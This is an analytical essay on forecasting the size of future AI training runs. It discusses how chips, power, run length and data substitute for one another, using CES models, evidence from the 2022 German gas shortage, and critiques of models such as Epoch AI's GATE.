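A developer can make some of these substitutions just by changing its plan for the next run. It can train for longer, cap the power its chips draw, use larger batches or move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving models, so a typical company could at most triple its training compute by stopping everything else. Epoch AI thinks that shifting compute towards training could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly.

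Other exchanges depend on deliveries or construction. Epoch's estimated waits increase with the size of the project:

| Change | Estimated wait |
|---|---|
| Renting up to a few thousand chips | almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
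| Adding machines to an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

How easily one input can replace another depends on how much notice the developer has. Suppose a developer has bought chips for a 5 GW campus and plans a 100-day run, but learns a year ahead that the site will have only 4 GW. If the developer changes nothing, a fifth of the chips will sit idle and it will lose 20% of the planned compute.

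By the cube rule, capping the power of all the chips to fit within 4 GW would reduce the loss to 16%. Extending the run to 125 days would recover all the lost FLOP. If the run still had to finish on the same date, it would have to start 25 days earlier, which would reduce its effective compute by about 7% if methods improve threefold a year. The developer could order newer chips that do 40% more work per watt, but those chips would have to use five-eighths of the campus's power to make up the whole shortfall. With three years' notice, the developer could build a second site for the missing gigawatt and keep the original schedule.

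## Estimating an elasticity of substitution from observed choices

Engineering calculations can show how far chips, power and time could replace one another, but economists usually estimate σ from how buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. This method needs only prices and quantities, and it can pick up adjustments an engineer might not think of. However, it works only under conditions that data on AI companies rarely meet.

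### Reading σ from a slope

For a buyer who minimizes cost, the CES function implies a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(x₁/x₂) = constant + σ × ln(p₂/p₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two inputs and p₁ and p₂ are their prices. A researcher with many observations of prices and quantities fits a line through them and takes its slope as σ.

The estimated slope is wrong if technology changes at the same time as prices. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and the relative price of chips halves, which by itself would raise the number of chips per megawatt by 41%. In the same year, a new server design triples the number of chips per megawatt that buyers want at any price. Chips per megawatt rise 4.2-fold, and a researcher who attributes the whole rise to the price change estimates σ as 2.1.

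Contracts cause the opposite error by delaying buyers' response to prices. If buyers can make only a third of the adjustment within the year, the slope is about 0.17. This is a fair estimate of their one-year response but understates what they could do with more time. Demand can also affect prices. A rush to build data centers raises both the number of chips sold and their price, which can make the slope negative.

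Power is harder still, because its market price may not reflect how scarce it is. A developer waiting for a grid connection can't buy more electricity at the listed price, so another megawatt is worth much more to the developer than that price. The regression requires this higher value, called the shadow price, which nobody publishes.

### Compute and researchers at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu applied the method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their inputs are research compute, K, and staff, H. With w as the wage and r as the price of compute, the baseline equation is

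ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

It gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

Their alternative starts from the idea that a researcher needs experiments close in size to the best current models, and that these get more expensive as models grow. It therefore replaces K with the number of such experiments the company can afford, K/T, where T is the compute the company uses to train its models. Each experiment then costs r × T. Rearranging gives

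ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

Adding only a term for T lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, so the natural reading is that σ is about 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's training runs and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff triples. Compute per researcher has risen 333-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is about 2.5. But the company can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each now costs 100 times more relative to wages. Experiments per researcher have fallen by a factor of three, so σ is about 0.24.

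Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changes σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is correct. The alternative depends on research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs the alternative is supposed to study. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the alternative accounts for 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the baseline.

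They repeated both regressions with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, compute and researchers | σ, experiments and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

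A change in researchers' productivity could raise both wages and compute per researcher. To address this, the estimate in the last row uses only the price variation predicted by local wages for skilled workers, since those wages should not depend on how AI research works.

The baseline estimate of σ falls below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. That changes the answer to the question they set out to resolve, whether σ is above or below 1, so their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout overstates how robust the baseline is. The alternative estimate is also less precise than it looks. With the larger of its two published standard errors, 0.42, a σ as high as 0.7 would still be consistent with the data.

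None of these numbers belongs in a forecast of the largest training run, because they describe how companies combine compute and people to discover better methods. A training run combines chips, power, time and text. A developer short of power can't make up the missing FLOP by hiring researchers, although better methods might help it do more with the FLOP it has.

### A forecast about Russian gas

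A sudden shortage avoids some of these problems, because quantities change a lot before technology can. In early 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia and had to consider what would happen if the supply stopped. Many industry leaders said their factories could hardly replace gas. If that were also true of the whole economy, output would fall in proportion to the gas supply.

In *What if?*, published less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) forecast a short-run loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. They expected other suppliers and a switch to coal in power stations to replace part of the lost gas, leaving other users with 30% less. Their most detailed model, with 30 industries trading across 40 countries, gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3%. A simpler CES model with σ = 0.1 gave a loss of 2.2% from the gas shortage.

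The σ of 0.1 was based on studies of how gas use responds to price. If the price and quantity of all other inputs stay the same, σ equals the percentage fall in gas use for each 1% rise in the price of gas. A 2017 review of earlier estimates put that fall at 0.18% within a year, so 0.1 was deliberately pessimistic.

For a wider shortage of oil, gas and coal, they went no lower than σ = 0.04 because of what lower values would imply for prices. With 10% less energy, energy becomes 2.6 times as expensive if σ is 0.1 and almost 10 times as expensive if σ is 0.04. If σ were 0, energy would absorb all spending and every other input would be worthless. Forecasters can run the same check on a supposed power shortage. If power were the only limit and σ were 0, spare chips would have no value, so a healthy rental market for them would be evidence against that combination.

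Other forecasts put the loss much higher. Germany's central bank expected up to 5.1%, and studies funded by trade unions and business associations gave figures from 6% to almost 13%. The economist Tom Krebs wrote one of the studies for the unions, and his highest estimate was 12%. In a revised version, he also expected an immediate embargo to cause permanent economic damage.

### What happened when the gas stopped

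Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and ended them on August 31. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the following winter with the forecasts. From July to March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points, and consumption fell by about 20%. Together these exceed the loss because part of the gas went into storage. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less.

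German GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then barely moved for most of 2023. Under fixed proportions, industrial production would have fallen by about 26%, but it declined only slightly. The chemical company BASF, whose chief executive had warned that losing Russian gas could destroy the German economy, cut ammonia production in Germany and made more at its plants abroad.

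The same figures give a rough estimate of σ. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% while consumption fell by 20%, so gas became about five times as expensive relative to everything else. That implies a σ of about 0.14, close to the 0.18 in the earlier studies. It would be 0.2 if the average price over the whole period only tripled, which is possible because the 4% was near the peak.

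### How good a test was it?

Moll and Schularick helped write the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own work. They acknowledge that actual GDP can't be compared directly with the forecast, which estimated the loss relative to an economy with no cutoff. Germany was still recovering from the pandemic and might have grown faster without the cutoff. Krebs and the economist Isabella Weber make this argument in The Business Standard's *Who's afraid of price controls?*. They put the short-run loss at 4% of output and call the slump comparable to those of 2008 and the pandemic.

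Their figure is above the 3% upper limit that Bachmann and colleagues gave, but it doesn't support fixed proportions. In a simple CES model where gas is 1% of costs, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 4% if σ is about 0.04. Some of the loss may also have come from consumers spending less as energy bills rose. Moll and colleagues think the biggest gap in their original analysis was leaving out this effect.

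The shortage was also smaller and slower than forecast. Consumption fell by 20% rather than 30%, and companies had several months of warning. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have coped with a cutoff in April. Its gas stores were 65% full at the end of winter, and the Russian gas it imported after April 1 equaled about 40% of storage capacity, so without that gas the stores would still have been 25% full. This shows that the gas would have lasted, but gives little indication of how high prices would have gone.

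Policy mattered too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that events had confirmed the forecasts but noted that such models assume governments leave price signals in place. Germany largely did so by paying households and companies based on their past consumption instead of capping the price of gas, so anyone who used less still saved the full market price. Developers in a queue for grid connections face no comparable price, and a model that assumes one will overstate how efficiently the available power is allocated.

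For a forecast of training runs, the bigger problem is that a whole economy has options that a single energy-intensive activity lacks. Germany could import ammonia and produce more of other things. A training run is more like an ammonia plant than the German economy, and output in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%.

### Fixed proportions that add up to something smoother

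Both the factory managers and the economists could be right about σ, because it tends to be higher for a whole industry than for each plant. Moll and colleagues cite the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that firms with σ = 0 can add up to an economy with a Cobb–Douglas production function, for which σ is 1. Crop scientists found the same when they averaged over uneven soil. Houthakker's firms differ in how much of each input they need, so a shortage shifts production towards the firms that need the least of the scarce input.

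Suppose a company uses 50 megawatts for old chips and 50 for new ones that do twice as much work per watt, so the old chips produce 50 units of compute and the new ones produce 100. The company then loses 20 megawatts, or 20% of its power. If it cuts both groups equally, it loses 20% of its output. If it switches off only old chips, it loses 20 units out of 150, or 13%. In that case output falls by a smaller percentage than power, even though the company hasn't substituted chips for power.

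This helps forecast a company's total compute, but it helps less with its largest run, because a new campus full of identical chips has no inefficient ones to switch off first.

### The cost share matters as much as σ

The German case shows how much even slight substitution can help. With 20% less gas, output falls by 20% if σ is 0 but by only 2.7% if σ is 0.05. Moll and colleagues point out that the loss is this small partly because gas is only 1% of costs. If it were 2%, the loss would be 4.5%.

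Power is a much larger part of the cost of a training run. At the 2024 prices given earlier, power plants and electricity added as much as 20% to the price of a chip, which makes power about a sixth of their combined cost. The table uses the CES function to compare the two cases, with all other inputs unchanged.

| σ | 20% less gas, 1% of costs | 20% less power, a sixth of costs | 50% less power, a sixth of costs |
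|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 11% |

A forecaster who applies the German lesson without adjusting for the cost share would therefore be far too optimistic. For a 20% shortage of power, raising σ from 0 to 0.2 gives most of the benefit, so σ is worth measuring carefully in that range. For a 50% shortage, the difference between 0.2 and 0.5 still matters a lot.

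### One year or five

Elasticities usually rise with time. A glassworks, for example, needs time to switch its furnace from gas to oil. The 2017 review that Bachmann and colleagues used found that the response of gas use to its price rises from 0.18 within a year to 0.68 in the long run. For energy in general, it rises from 0.22 to 0.58. A study of gas in British manufacturing found a smaller rise, from 0.16 to 0.24.

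The economists Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson find a similar pattern for energy in the American economy, with σ near zero in the short run and higher over decades. In their account, expensive energy leads companies to develop technology that uses less of it. The power ceiling already includes yearly gains in the work chips do per watt, so a forecaster should count only gains beyond that trend towards σ.

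For a run one year away, engineering data are still the best evidence on substitution between chips and power. In the earlier example of a campus that lost a fifth of its power, capping the chips reduced the loss of compute from 20% to 16%. With power at a sixth of costs, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.03. A forecaster might reasonably use 0.05 for a single campus with a fixed schedule, and up to 0.2 for a company that can move work between sites. Neither value accounts for longer runs, which the forecaster should model separately.

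For a five-year horizon, 0.5 is a sensible central value for σ between chips and power, with a range from 0.2 to 0.7. These figures rest on an analogy with energy use elsewhere, since no one seems to have estimated this σ from AI companies' own choices. They also assume that the developer foresees the shortage and can change its chips and sites in response. If it learns of the shortage only a year before the run, the one-year value applies, however far ahead the run was forecast. A developer can choose the size of its model shortly before training starts, so the scaling-law value of about 0.75 for the trade-off between parameters and text suits both horizons.

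With these values, a forecaster who assumes fixed proportions would underestimate next year's run by about 9% whether power is 20% or 50% short. For a run five years away, the underestimate would be 17% if power is 20% short and 42% if it is 50% short.

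## Building and solving a joint-optimization model

To turn an estimate of σ into a forecast, a forecaster needs a model of what the developer wants to produce, what it can buy and at what price. The forecaster can build a small one from Epoch AI's 2024 figures for power and chips.

### From a list of inputs to a structure

The forecaster first chooses the output to maximize. If it is FLOP, the model doesn't need to include the stock of text, but the forecaster must cap the length of the run. If it is quality, both the stock of text and the age of the methods matter.

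Inputs that must work together belong in one group. Chips and power are the obvious pair, since neither computes anything alone. Run length multiplies what they produce, and text comes in last:

capacity = [a·power^ρ + (1 − a)·chips^ρ]^(1/ρ)

compute = capacity × run length

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The developer chooses the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D so that 6ND equals the compute and D does not exceed the stock of text. Latency can remain a hard cap on compute for a given run length. A forecast in FLOP uses only the first two lines.

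Each level has its own elasticity of substitution. For a run one year away, it is 0.05 to 0.2 between power and chips and about 0.75 between parameters and text.

Inputs can safely be grouped if nothing outside the group affects the best mix inside it. Chips and power can be grouped, because a shortage of text gives a developer no reason to change the number of chips per megawatt. But nesting also forces text to be as good a substitute for chips as for power. *Empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution of a KLEM production function* (Malliet and Reynès, 2022) uses a more general function to avoid such restrictions. More general functions have their own problems, as the crop scientists found when their quadratics predicted that extra water would reduce the harvest. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* (Perroni and Rutherford, 1996) tests three popular general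 functions against an elaborate nested CES function that is globally regular, meaning that it behaves sensibly at every combination of inputs. Global regularity is valuable in a forecast that goes well beyond past data.

The inputs also must not overlap. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) combines compute and data in a CES function with σ ≈ 0.83, a value chosen to match the form of the scaling laws. But its loss formula replaces the parameters in the Chinchilla formula with compute, which already includes the number of tokens, so it counts data twice.

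### The reference point and the weights

The inputs to the CES function must be scaled so that one unit of each can be used together with nothing idle. One unit of power is about 8 GW, Epoch AI's central estimate, which supports a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. One unit of chips is the number needed for the same run. Epoch AI estimated that the available chips could support 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 4.5 units.

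Forecasters should compare ceilings at the same run length, but here the power figure assumed a run of about six months and the chip figure a little over four. At six months, the chip figure would be about 6.3 units. The example keeps 4.5, which, with equal weights, lowers the output by about 5% at σ = 0.5 and 15% at σ = 1.

The weight a is power's share of total cost at the reference point, provided that developers can buy as much of both inputs as they want at the listed prices. Epoch expected power infrastructure for the chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030, which gives power a weight of 2/7. If power is scarcer than its price reflects, it should have a higher weight. Equal weights correspond to a developer that values power at 2.5 times its listed price.

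### How much substitution adds

The table gives the output from one unit of power and 4.5 units of chips, where 1 means 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It also shows how many months of growth in training compute, at fourfold a year, would equal each gain.

| σ | Output, equal weights | Months gained | Output, power weighted 2/7 | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
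| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 4.3 | 2.25 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.88 | 5.5 | 2.63 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 6.5 | 2.93 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 7.7 | 3.24 | 10.2 |

At σ = 0.5, a sensible central value for a run five years away, the developer could reach 3.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with equal weights or 4.5 × 10²⁹ with weights based on cost. Both are much larger than 2 × 10²⁹, but growth at the trend rate would cover the difference in four to seven months. Even at σ = 2, it would take less than a year. The choice of method therefore matters much less for estimating the year in which a run of a given size becomes possible than for estimating the size of the largest possible run in 2030.

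The weights matter about as much as σ. Lowering power's weight from 1/2 to 2/7 increases output more than raising σ from 0.5 to 1 does. Raising the weight to 3/4 cuts output at σ = 0.5 to 1.24. Forecasters argue about elasticities and often set the weights without comment, but the weights seem to deserve more scrutiny than the elasticities.

When σ is below 1, the cap on output with one unit of power and unlimited chips is

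1 × a^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5, the cap is 2 with equal weights and 3.5 with power weighted 2/7. It rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI research rather than training runs, lists caps for equal weights: 4 when ρ is −0.5, 32 when it is −0.2 and 1,024 when it is −0.1. The last two correspond to σ of 0.83 and 0.91, which are too close to distinguish with any dataset on AI.

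The cap also helps check a proposed σ, because an engineer can judge a cap more easily than an elasticity. Under the earlier assumptions about server power, extra chips running at reduced power could raise the output of an existing data center by about 5%. With equal weights, a cap of 1.05 implies a σ of about 0.07. Using a σ of 0.5 assumes adjustments other than running chips at reduced power, such as different chips or new sites.

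### Substitution against the statistics of the minimum

Simulating Epoch AI's four ceilings as independent halved the forecast, from 2 × 10²⁹ to 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is equivalent to a six-month delay if training compute grows fourfold a year. Substitution between inputs would offset this if it doubled the output, which requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83 with equal weights, or 0.41 with power weighted 2/7. For plausible values, substitution therefore raises the forecast by about the same factor as treating the ceilings as independent lowers it.

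Multiplying the two corrections gives only a rough guide. The next table instead shows the result of solving the model in every simulated case, with power and chips as the only inputs and equal weights on both. The simulations use Epoch's central estimates and the widths of its 80% intervals, and treat the two inputs as independent.

| σ | Output from the central estimates (FLOP) | Median over simulated cases (FLOP) |
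|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.2 × 10²⁹ |

At σ = 0.5, uncertainty still lowers the forecast by about a quarter, much as it does under fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the loss disappears. The logarithm of output is then a weighted average of the logarithms of the inputs, so a shortage of one and a surplus of the other cancel out. (This holds for the median of lognormal inputs, and the mean behaves differently.)

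### Replacing hard limits with supply curves

Both tables treat power as a fixed quantity, but a developer who offers more money can usually get more of it. A supply curve describes how much more. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses a standard form for compute:

quantity = κ × price^η

Here κ sets the size of the market and η is the elasticity of supply. Doubling the quantity raises the price by 41% if η is 2 and quadruples it if η is 0.5. As η approaches 0, the curve becomes a hard limit, so the ceiling is a special case of a supply curve, just as fixed proportions are a special case of the CES function.

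Suppose one unit of chips costs $100 billion, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for a six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the price doesn't rise. Power has η = 0.5, an invented figure. The developer buys the cheapest gigawatts first, and the eighth costs $5 billion, which matches Epoch's 40%. The total budget is $270 billion. The table gives the largest run in units of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power weighted 2/7.

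| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 8 GW at any price | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| More power at a rising price | 1.85 | 1.97 |

With a hard limit, the choice of σ changes the answer by 77%. With a supply curve, it changes the answer by 6%, even though power quickly becomes expensive. A developer can respond to a shortage by buying more of the scarce input or by replacing it with something else, and having one option makes the other much less necessary. It is therefore more useful to find out whether 8 GW is a hard limit or only the amount available at normal prices than to find the exact value of σ. Epoch AI's account suggests that more power is available at a higher price. Its 2024 report estimated that a developer willing to pay would wait three to five years for a rapid expansion of gas or solar power.

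### Equal gains per dollar, and shadow prices

The best plan in the bottom-right cell is to buy 12 GW of power and 2.25 units of chips. At that point, another $1 billion adds about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP whether the developer spends it on chips or on power. This is the general condition for a solution:

gain from one more unit of power / cost of that unit = gain from one more unit of chips / cost of that unit

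If the two sides differed, the developer could get a larger run by moving money to the side with the higher gain. Suppose it had followed the fixed recipe and bought 1.85 units of each. If σ is really 0.5, the last $1 billion spent on power would add less than a third as much as $1 billion spent on chips, so the developer should have bought fewer gigawatts.

The gain from another $1 billion is the shadow price of the budget, and hard limits have shadow prices too. In the top-right cell, the developer reaches the 8 GW power limit and spends the rest of its money on 2.57 units of chips. One more gigawatt would add as much compute as about $33 billion of extra chips, though its listed price is $5 billion. The budget and the power limit bind, but the chip limit of 4.5 units doesn't, so its shadow price is zero.

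With more than about $460 billion, the developer would run out of chips to buy before it ran out of money, so power and chips would be the binding constraints. A 1% increase in power would raise output by 0.64%, and a 1% increase in chips would raise it by 0.36%, even though chips are four and a half times as plentiful. In a minimum-of-ceilings estimate, the same increase in power would raise output by the full 1%, and the increase in chips would have no effect.

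*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of a real shadow price for power. The study compared grid connections with off-grid gas plants and off-grid solar panels with batteries across the United States. It valued each hour a chip waits for power at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips and a design load of 131 megawatts would lose $2.1 billion a year while waiting, or about $1.80 for every kilowatt-hour it lacks, compared with 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for grid power in Houston.

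At such values, speed matters more than the price of electricity. Grid power was usually cheapest when Newkirk and colleagues ignored delays. When they included the cost of delays, solar with direct-current wiring became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or about 55% if gas plants took three years instead of four. In the median location, solar was cheaper than the grid if a chip-hour was worth more than $1.61.

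The $1.80 figure assumes that the chips already exist and sit idle. A developer who sees the delay coming can order chips later and get better ones, so it loses less. But even a quarter of that amount would be several times the market price of power, so a model that used the market price would set power purchases too low.

Shadow prices also fall as supply grows. *AI for AI* (2026) models investment in power for data centers and finds that building stops once supply is ample, because investment depends on the value of additional power rather than the value of the total supply. A forecaster should therefore recalculate shadow prices after every large change in the plan.

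### GATE and other models that optimize investment

The best-known model of this type is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. In it, a single planner for the whole world divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better hardware and software. The planner also divides compute between training models and running them. The planner's goal is to maximize the value of consumption over time, with later years discounted.

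GATE has a supply curve for compute in which the price depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock grows by a fraction g in a year, the last unit costs

(1 + b·g)^(χ − 1)

times its normal price. The constant b sets how soon costs start to rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2 because chip factories are slow to build. With b = 1 and χ = 3, doubling the stock within a year makes the last unit four times as expensive.

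The planner can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. In GATE, 10 to 100 times as much compute per task replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. A forecaster who cares about what AI systems can do, rather than the size of the run, would want to include this tradeoff.

But GATE can't show whether power or chips will limit a training run, because it merges chips, chip factories and data centers into one stock of compute. It also leaves out data and latency. Its only physical limit is the heat the Earth can shed, which allows 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, too much to constrain a training run in 2030. Epoch lists electricity and chip manufacturing among the limits to add in future work.

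GATE's figure for the largest training run is the total of all the compute that the planner has ever assigned to training. The justification is that compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. If several developers were competing, the largest run would use only part of it.

The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* criticized GATE's default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, conclude from the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* that much larger investment in AI would be justified. Epoch AI is more careful in the documentation, describing the results as conditional on the assumptions and the quantities as unreliable. It also warns that the solver sometimes fails to find the true optimum, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump, which is good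 advice for any joint model.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a successor in 2026, and other recent models combine the inputs differently. *Power Couple?* (2026) has a developer choose how capable a model to build, but combines hardware, buildings and labor into a single cost of compute that depends only on the energy source. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to a large energy model. Higher prices reduce demand for computing in that model, but electricity use per FLOP follows a set path, so σ between power and hardware is 0.

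*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) goes furthest, combining GPU clusters, data centers and the weights of trained models into one input called AI capital. A training run produces trained weights, so using this input in a forecast of training runs would count a run's output among its inputs. The paper calls its production function nested, yet the formula gives labor, AI capital and other capital the same elasticity. That elasticity affects the welfare results more than any other parameter.

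### How joint models go wrong

The most common fault is inventing the elasticities, which can make the estimate too high or too low. With equal weights, elasticities from 0.2 to 0.7, the range for a five-year horizon, give outputs from 1.19 to 1.88. Energy modellers have the same problem even with much better data. Brockway, Heun and Santos (2017), in *Energy-Extended CES Aggregate Production*, warn that scattered guidance leads to poorly specified functions, which then feed into climate policy. The elasticity can even change the direction of a result. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labor and AI passes a threshold, in which case it lowers them. A forecaster should at least publish the result for σ = 0 next to the preferred one, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from the assumed elasticity.

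A CES function can also fail far from its reference point. With 100 units of power, 200 of the hypothetical chips that run at 70% speed on half power give 140 units of compute, and a CES function with equal weights fits this if σ is about 0.85. For 450 chips, the same function predicts about 202 units. The chips have no lower setting, so the true figure is still 140 and the forecast is 44% too high. The forecast is instead too low if new methods appear that nobody used within the measured range, as stronger regularization did for repeated text.

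Forethought points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of inputs varies only about twofold, and calls extrapolation over several orders of magnitude "heroic". The example of 4.5 units of chips to one of power is less extreme, but it is also outside that range. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016) propose letting σ change over time, though they would rather base energy models on physical principles. For training runs, the physical approach would be to list the developer's actual options, such as power settings, run lengths and sites, and let the solver choose among them. This takes more work, but it excludes options that don't exist.

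Ignoring lead times makes the estimate too high. A modeller who applies the five-year σ of 0.5 to next year's run would predict a 64% gain in the equal-weights example, whereas a σ of 0.05 gives 4%. Supply curves also depend on the date. In the study by Newkirk and colleagues, off-grid solar takes 24 months, gas at least 40, and a grid connection 30 to 60. For a run that starts in 18 months, none of these can add power, so the power limit is hard. In the example with a $270 billion budget, a modeller who used the long-run supply curve for that run would report 1.85 or 1.97 instead of 1.00 or 1.77.

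The estimate can also be too high because one company's best plan may be impossible for all companies to follow at once. Epoch AI's GATE paper notes that the price of compute is roughly constant for small purchases but rises sharply for the world as a whole. Suppose the supply curve with η = 0.5 describes the market for power, and one developer buys a quarter of the total. If only that developer buys 50% more, the price rises by 27%, but if all its rivals do the same, the price rises by 125%. The forecaster therefore has to solve for all the large buyers together or give the developer a supply curve that covers only the power its rivals don't buy.

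## Checking a forecast against what happened

A reader can check the arithmetic in a forecast for 2030 and compare its inputs with what companies have built since it was published, though nobody can score the forecast itself yet. A teaching calculator from a Stanford University course is good to practice on because its errors are easy to find. It estimates how fast the supply of AI computing can grow by taking the smallest of four growth rates, a rule the course calls Liebig's law applied to computing.

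### The minimum of four growth rates

| Input | Default growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 45% | Total FLOP/s of the AI chips made in a year |
| Network | 35% | Bandwidth between chips and between servers |
| Memory | 28% | Memory bandwidth of each new generation of chips |
| Energy | 15% | Power available to AI data centers |

With these settings, supply grows by 15% a year. The actual growth rate is about ten times that. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 150% a year.

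The slowest-growing input limits the growth of computing only once it is also the scarcest, and growth rates alone can't show which input is scarcest. Suppose there is enough power for five times as many chips as exist. If chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, the spare power will last about seven years. Computing will grow by 45% a year until then and by 15% a year afterwards.

The calculator also leaves out slack, the supply that AI can take from other uses. Its 15% annual growth rate matches the central rate Epoch AI used in 2024 for all American data centers, but AI accounted for only 3 of their 40 GW. If the total grows by 15% a year and ordinary computing by 8%, AI's part grows from 3 GW to about 10 GW in two years, or about 80% a year.

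Finally, the calculator compares watts with FLOP, but leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so 80% more power supports 1.8 × 1.4 = 2.5 times as much computing. This closely matches the observed growth, though partly by luck, because the 3 GW is a small difference between two large estimates. Still, the calculation shows that total power can grow by 15% while AI computing grows by 150%. The memory figure has a similar fault because it describes bandwidth per chip, and total bandwidth also grows with the number of chips.

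The calculator's growth rate for demand, 310% a year, is also inconsistent with its definition of demand as the FLOP that AI consumes. After three years, consumption would be 69 times its starting level, while supply would be only 1.5 times its starting level. Developers can't consume more computing than exists, even if they want to. The 310% rate is a 4.1-fold annual increase, the rate at which training compute for the most notable models has grown since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

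The course calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that its inputs depend on one another and that several can limit a system at once. The corrections above don't involve substitution and would be necessary even if σ were 0, so the calculator's failure is not evidence for joint optimization.

### Chip growth passes, the starting level doesn't

The 2024 chip forecast was more accurate. Epoch AI assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, a range that includes the observed 2.5-fold growth. If chips did get 44% faster, production must have grown by about 74% a year, somewhat more than the 60% in the central calculation.

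This test is fairly easy to pass because the forecast range is wide. Over six years, growth at the top of the range gives 13 times as much annual production as growth at the bottom. The result also depends on the period. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market, and an Epoch AI series that starts in 2022 shows total computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, which is above the range. The forecast began in 2024, so growth since then is the fair comparison. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

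The total stock of compute, however, was larger than forecast. The 2024 figures imply a world stock of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year, followed by production of 2 million in 2024 and 4.6 million in 2025, for a total of about 9 million by the end of 2025. Actual sales had reached about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Part of the gap arises because the rough calculation counts only H100s as new production, and Nvidia makes a little over 60% of the total. But Nvidia's share alone would be about 12 million, still more than the 9 million forecast.

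The leading developer's share of the chips has fallen. The central assumption of 26% was based on Google owning a third of the world's AI chips. Google now owns about a quarter, so using 80% of its chips for training would give it 20% of the world's total. That share is a quarter smaller, but the total stock is twice as large, so the leading developer still has more chips than the 2024 figures implied.

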